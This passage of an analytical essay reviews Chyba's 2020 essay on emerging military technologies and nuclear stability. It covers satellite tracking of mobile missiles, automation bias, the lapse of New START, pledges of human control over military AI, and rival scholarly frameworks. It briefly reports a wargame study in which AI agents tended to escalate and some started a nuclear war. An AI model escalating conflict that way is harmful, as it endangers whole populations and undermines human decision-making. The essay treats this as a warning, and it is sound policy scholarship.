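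Countries could also build more missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, predicted in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that better tracking would cause arms races for this reason. It reported that the United States, Russia and China were sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), Fetter and Sankaran also warn of an arms race if new technologies make it possible to track mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. But they think the same technologies might help countries deceive an enemy and protect their forces.

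It is hard to predict whether hiding or finding will improve faster. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a related contest between states trying to build their first nuclear weapons in secret and the inspectors and intelligence agencies trying to catch them. They assume that commercial AI steadily improves the tools for building and concealing a bomb, while detection improves in occasional jumps. If those tools double in capability every three years, the model gives an average of 0.17 undetected attempts to build a bomb over ten years. If they double every seven months, the average is 0.40. A large early investment in detection cuts the 0.17 almost to zero but the 0.40 only to 0.39.

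Allison and Herzog chose many of their numbers for plausibility and do not offer them as a forecast. Their results also don't apply directly to missiles that a state has already deployed. Commercial development may favor the side searching for those missiles, because companies already sell satellite images and have a strong incentive to improve them, while the market for hiding missile launchers is small.

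### Machine speed and automation bias

Chyba worries most about states combining these technologies. Surveillance could locate a mobile missile, and an accurate hypersonic weapon could reach it before it moved away. The other side might then attack the surveillance satellites or the computers that support them. In a conventional war, both sides would have reasons to use many of these capabilities without intending a nuclear strike, but neither could be certain of the other's intentions.

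AI could also leave people less time to find out what is happening. If one side's systems can act at "machine speed", the other has to keep up or fight at a disadvantage. Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can still disagree with the machine's conclusions. But an AI would have selected and interpreted much of the person's information, and people may trust it even when they have good reason not to, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

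Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues in which participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid did not report and followed its recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In war, too, misplaced confidence in the Patriot system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to American missiles hitting friendly aircraft in 2003.

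Too little trust can be dangerous as well. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and later about the right amount. An officer who distrusted a good AI system might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz recommends training operators in what the algorithms can and can't do. Horowitz also says there is little evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces, because militaries have barely begun to use it there.

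Horowitz predicts that states will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their second-strike forces would survive. If so, satellite tracking could do harm even if nobody used it for an attack, because a country that feared losing its mobile missiles would have more reason to automate its warning and response, much as Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States.

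## How have Chyba's advice and the essay itself fared since 2020?

Governments have taken up some of the easier parts of Chyba's advice. The United States, Russia and China have announced talks on nuclear risks, and the United States and China have said that people should stay in control of military AI, though with few details. But New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and no treaty now limits hypersonic weapons or surveillance satellites. Scholars have cited the essay, but few seem to have used its questions.

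### What Chyba recommends

Chyba thinks formal arms control is technically possible for some new technologies, such as certain classes of hypersonic vehicle. The obstacles are mostly political. States want conventional versions of these weapons, a treaty would probably have to include several countries, and in 2020 the existing agreements between Washington and Moscow were collapsing.

Governments could also limit satellites, since they can track one another's well enough to verify numbers and orbits. A cap on numbers would also reduce space debris. Chyba suggests that states might agree not to build constellations so large and capable that they made road-mobile missiles vulnerable. In return for greater stability, states would give up some hope of limiting the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles on the ground. Chyba admits that an American government would struggle to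 persuade Congress and the public to accept this.

A satellite treaty might be harder to design than to verify. Other countries can count satellites, but they can't easily tell how sharp their cameras are or what software does with the pictures. A cap on their number low enough to protect mobile missiles might rule out the big constellations that provide internet service. It could also conflict with Chyba's preference for large early-warning constellations, so negotiators would have to agree on which satellites to limit.

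Chyba finds it hard to imagine any plausible inspection system for AI, because the technology is too widespread. Formal control of biotechnology also seems "fanciful" to him because of commercial incentives. For such cases, he mainly advises rivals to talk about how a crisis could turn nuclear and what might prevent it. For instance, American and Chinese officials could discuss what each side would assume if it lost an early-warning satellite during a conventional war.

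Military cooperation that came out of such talks would count as arms control in Schelling and Halperin's broad sense, which Chyba adopts, so his pessimism is about treaties that depend on inspection. Péczeli (2024) similarly argues in *The Washington Quarterly* that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but can't limit their development. The Arms Control Association (2020) is less resigned to the difficulty of monitoring AI and cyber operations. In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, it wants governments to identify the particular dangers of each technology and overcome the obstacles to controlling it.

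In their joint conclusion to the *Daedalus* issue, Chyba and Legvold accept that militaries will increasingly use AI to interpret data, but say it should not "enter or creep into" decisions to use nuclear weapons, whether by design or by accident. Chyba's own essay does not make this recommendation. They also report broad agreement among the issue's authors that the three largest nuclear powers should discuss which actions each would find most alarming. If treaties proved impossible, governments should try political agreements, which are easier to reach but easier for a later president to abandon.

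### The end of New START

Most of the issue's authors thought that the United States and Russia should extend New START from 2021 to 2026 and negotiate a successor in the meantime. Most also feared that neither would happen. The two governments agreed to the extension in early 2021 but did not negotiate a successor.

James Timbie, one of the contributors, had explained the main difficulty. Russia wanted any further agreement to cover other countries' nuclear forces, missile defences and conventional precision weapons, but China was unlikely to join a treaty and the United States was unlikely to accept limits on missile defence.

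Russia suspended its compliance with New START before the treaty ended, as Zatsepina (2026) notes in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, an article about AI and Russian ideas of deterrence. This weakened the exchange of information that Chyba thought helped stability. Brooks had warned in 2020 that the United States had no other way to get some of that information.

The two governments then failed to agree on a lasting political substitute. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement on what a future treaty might contain. Russia had publicly offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wasn't interested and said it wanted a better agreement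 that included China.

Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the United States for the treaty's end. He said Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again, as Mamrov (2026) reports in *Гатилов*, an article for Russian state media. This is one side's account, but it shows the kind of suspicion that monitoring might have reduced. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

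In a more hopeful development, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and agreed in a joint declaration to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This is close to what Chyba and Legvold recommended. The declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), doesn't mention AI, satellites or hypersonic weapons, though the dialogue could still include them.

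The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the leaders set out no steps towards limiting weapons or managing risks. But in a statement released before the meeting, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will join arms control. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that there was no timetable and that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

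The United States and Russia held three meetings of a strategic stability dialogue under President Biden, but Washington broke it off after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In both cases, talks stopped because relations had worsened. This is a serious problem for Chyba's advice, since rivals are most likely to misread each other when relations are bad.

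### Promises about AI

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to what Chyba and Legvold had recommended four years earlier. In May 2024, an American official had said that the United States would never leave such a decision to AI, and had urged Russia and China to say the same.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel might help the two governments clear up a mistake before it becomes a crisis, but only if it covers military systems and officials are willing to use it.

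Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen two months later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how an agreement would work.

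Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but it may require less of the people making them, because an officer who spends five seconds approving a computer's recommendation is "involved" in the decision. Even a promise of human control would not remove Chyba's worry about automation bias.

Zatsepina quotes a group from a Russian defence ministry research centre who wrote in 2021 that AI should "definitely" support decisions about strategic nuclear forces by analysing the political and military situation. Officials would still make the final decision. Zatsepina also cites Alice Saltini's finding that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all stress human control but differ over what AI may do in early warning, surveillance and decision support.

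The influence of such systems could be dangerous. In a study of simulated wargames that Zatsepina describes, AI agents tended to escalate, and some started a nuclear war. The games were highly simplified, and the agents commanded countries rather than advising generals. But if a military came to rely on an AI with similar tendencies, a promise about who makes the final decision might not help much.

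Other countries would also find it hard to check whether a government was keeping its promise. Chyba expected this in 2020, and the promises made so far don't solve the problem.

### How scholars have used the essay

The essay seems to have received no published reply or dedicated review. The most substantial response is probably the alternative framework by Krause, Peh and Warren.

Trinkunas and Lin use Chyba's essay more narrowly in their introduction to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable. They adopt its definition of new technologies, which they prefer to call "emerging", and cite it to support the claim that new technologies can upset leaders' expectations and routines during a crisis. They note that the definition resembles one implicit in a 2019 article by Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge. Chyba shares that article's finding that technologies have conditional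 and sometimes contradictory effects.

Trinkunas and Lin define the technologies slightly more loosely than Chyba, as militarily useful but "not yet widely fielded". Chyba excludes anything that even one country's military has openly deployed on a significant scale. Russia has repeatedly used hypersonic weapons against Ukraine, so at least some of these weapons may no longer be new by Chyba's definition, even though most countries don't have them.

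Chyba could reasonably answer that long-range nuclear gliders still belong on the list because their greatest potential effect in war remains undemonstrated, as was true of cyber weapons in 2020. But the case for calling cyber weapons new has since weakened. Trinkunas and Lin report that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. If a technology can stay "new" until its greatest potential effect has been demonstrated in war, the definition excludes very little.

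The war in Ukraine also gives some evidence about the dangers themselves. Both sides have used new weapons extensively, and Trinkunas and Lin find that this has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. They cautiously suggest that emerging technologies may be useful in war without leading to the use of nuclear weapons. They also note that in autumn 2022 the Biden administration was seriously worried that Russia would use a nuclear weapon on the battlefield.

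This should slightly reduce confidence in the more alarming predictions, but it doesn't test Chyba's main examples, which involve conflict between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear forces for Russia to threaten, and the United States and Russia have not fought each other directly.

### Does politics matter more than technology?

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to weapons and too little to what states want to do with them. The United States and its allies benefit from the existing international order, so Kroenig expects them to use new technology to deter attacks and preserve it. Russia and China want to change that order. If new technology gave either an advantage over a vulnerable American ally or partner, it could lead to a regional war that turned nuclear. Kroenig adds that the Soviet Union started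 thirteen of its seventeen Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents.

Kroenig criticizes a whole body of research rather than Chyba's essay in particular, and part of the criticism hardly applies to Chyba. Kroenig complains that analysts treat states as interchangeable and rarely name them, but Chyba insists on naming the adversaries, and most of the essay's examples involve particular American, Russian or Chinese forces.

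But Chyba's questions leave out the ambitions of the country that owns a technology, and Kroenig is right that these can matter a great deal. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 created more nuclear danger than any recent invention, and one doesn't need a new technology to explain it. An analyst who used only Chyba's framework could easily underestimate this kind of risk.

Kroenig's confidence in American intentions is harder to accept as a basis for stability. He finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" the United States or its allies using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China. Chinese leaders may find it much easier to imagine, and if they thought American satellites and missiles could destroy their nuclear forces, they might put those forces on higher alert whatever the United States intended.

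Kroenig also doubts that fear of losing its weapons would lead a state to start a nuclear war, since its other options would all be less risky. Chyba could agree and still worry, because some of those options, such as launch on warning, could start a nuclear war by mistake.

Kroenig and Chyba disagree most deeply about nuclear superiority. Kroenig argues that wars are more likely between equals, since each side can think it would win, and that clear nuclear superiority may therefore be more stable than parity. For Chyba, stability requires only that each side could retaliate devastatingly, not that their arsenals be equal. If the United States came close to being able to destroy all of China's missiles, China should become more cautious on Kroenig's reasoning, whereas Chyba would expect it to try to restore its ability to retaliate, perhaps by building more missiles or preparing to fire them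 sooner.

China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020, which fits Chyba's expectation better. The growth is not decisive evidence, because China may also want more weapons for prestige or to deter the United States from defending Taiwan. China could also become more cautious in a crisis while continuing to build weapons.

The two views lead to different policies. Kroenig wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead in innovation and prevent destabilising technologies from reaching Russia and China. Chyba would sometimes have the United States forgo a system it could afford, if rivals would see it as a threat to their second-strike forces.

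### Defence, and different ideas of deterrence

Nelson is more optimistic about the technologies themselves, concluding that cyber weapons, hypersonic glide vehicles, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons could all contribute to stability. Nelson judges each by whether it helps defenders and whether rivals can tell its defensive uses from its offensive ones.

This challenges general pessimism about new weapons more than Chyba's framework, which also covers defences and allows for stabilising effects. Nelson and Chyba differ more over arms control. Nelson favours limits on the qualities of weapons, while Chyba's satellite proposal depends partly on numbers that other countries can count. Qualities may matter more in a war, but some are much easier to check than others. A rival can observe how far a glider flies in a test, but would have much more trouble finding out what an autonomous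 drone's software allows it to attack.

Zatsepina challenges any framework that assumes rivals understand deterrence in the same way. In Western usage, deterrence mainly means discouraging an attack by threatening to respond. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and can include acting first to limit what an opponent does. Russian doctrine combines nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and information operations, and is deliberately vague about when and how Russia would retaliate.

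Zatsepina fears that AI will make the resulting misunderstandings worse. Even when working as designed, an American system trained on Western assumptions might interpret a Russian move meant to restrain the United States as preparation for an attack, or fail to recognise a serious warning. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear forces.

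This argument supports Chyba's advice in one respect, though it isn't a reply to Chyba. Using Chyba's framework means judging whether a rival could misinterpret a technology's use, and analysts in Washington can't judge that reliably by imagining themselves in Moscow. Talking to Russian officials would help, and Zatsepina also recommends transparency and confidence-building measures.

Yet a government that relies on ambiguity to deter its enemies has a reason not to explain exactly what would make it use nuclear weapons. Zatsepina also describes a Russian military tradition of "reflexive control", shaping what opponents believe so that they choose what Russia wants. American officials would have to consider whether their counterparts were describing Russia's real fears or trying to influence American decisions. Talks are more likely to succeed when neither side benefits from confusion about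 the subject, such as how to tell the other side quickly that a warning system has failed.
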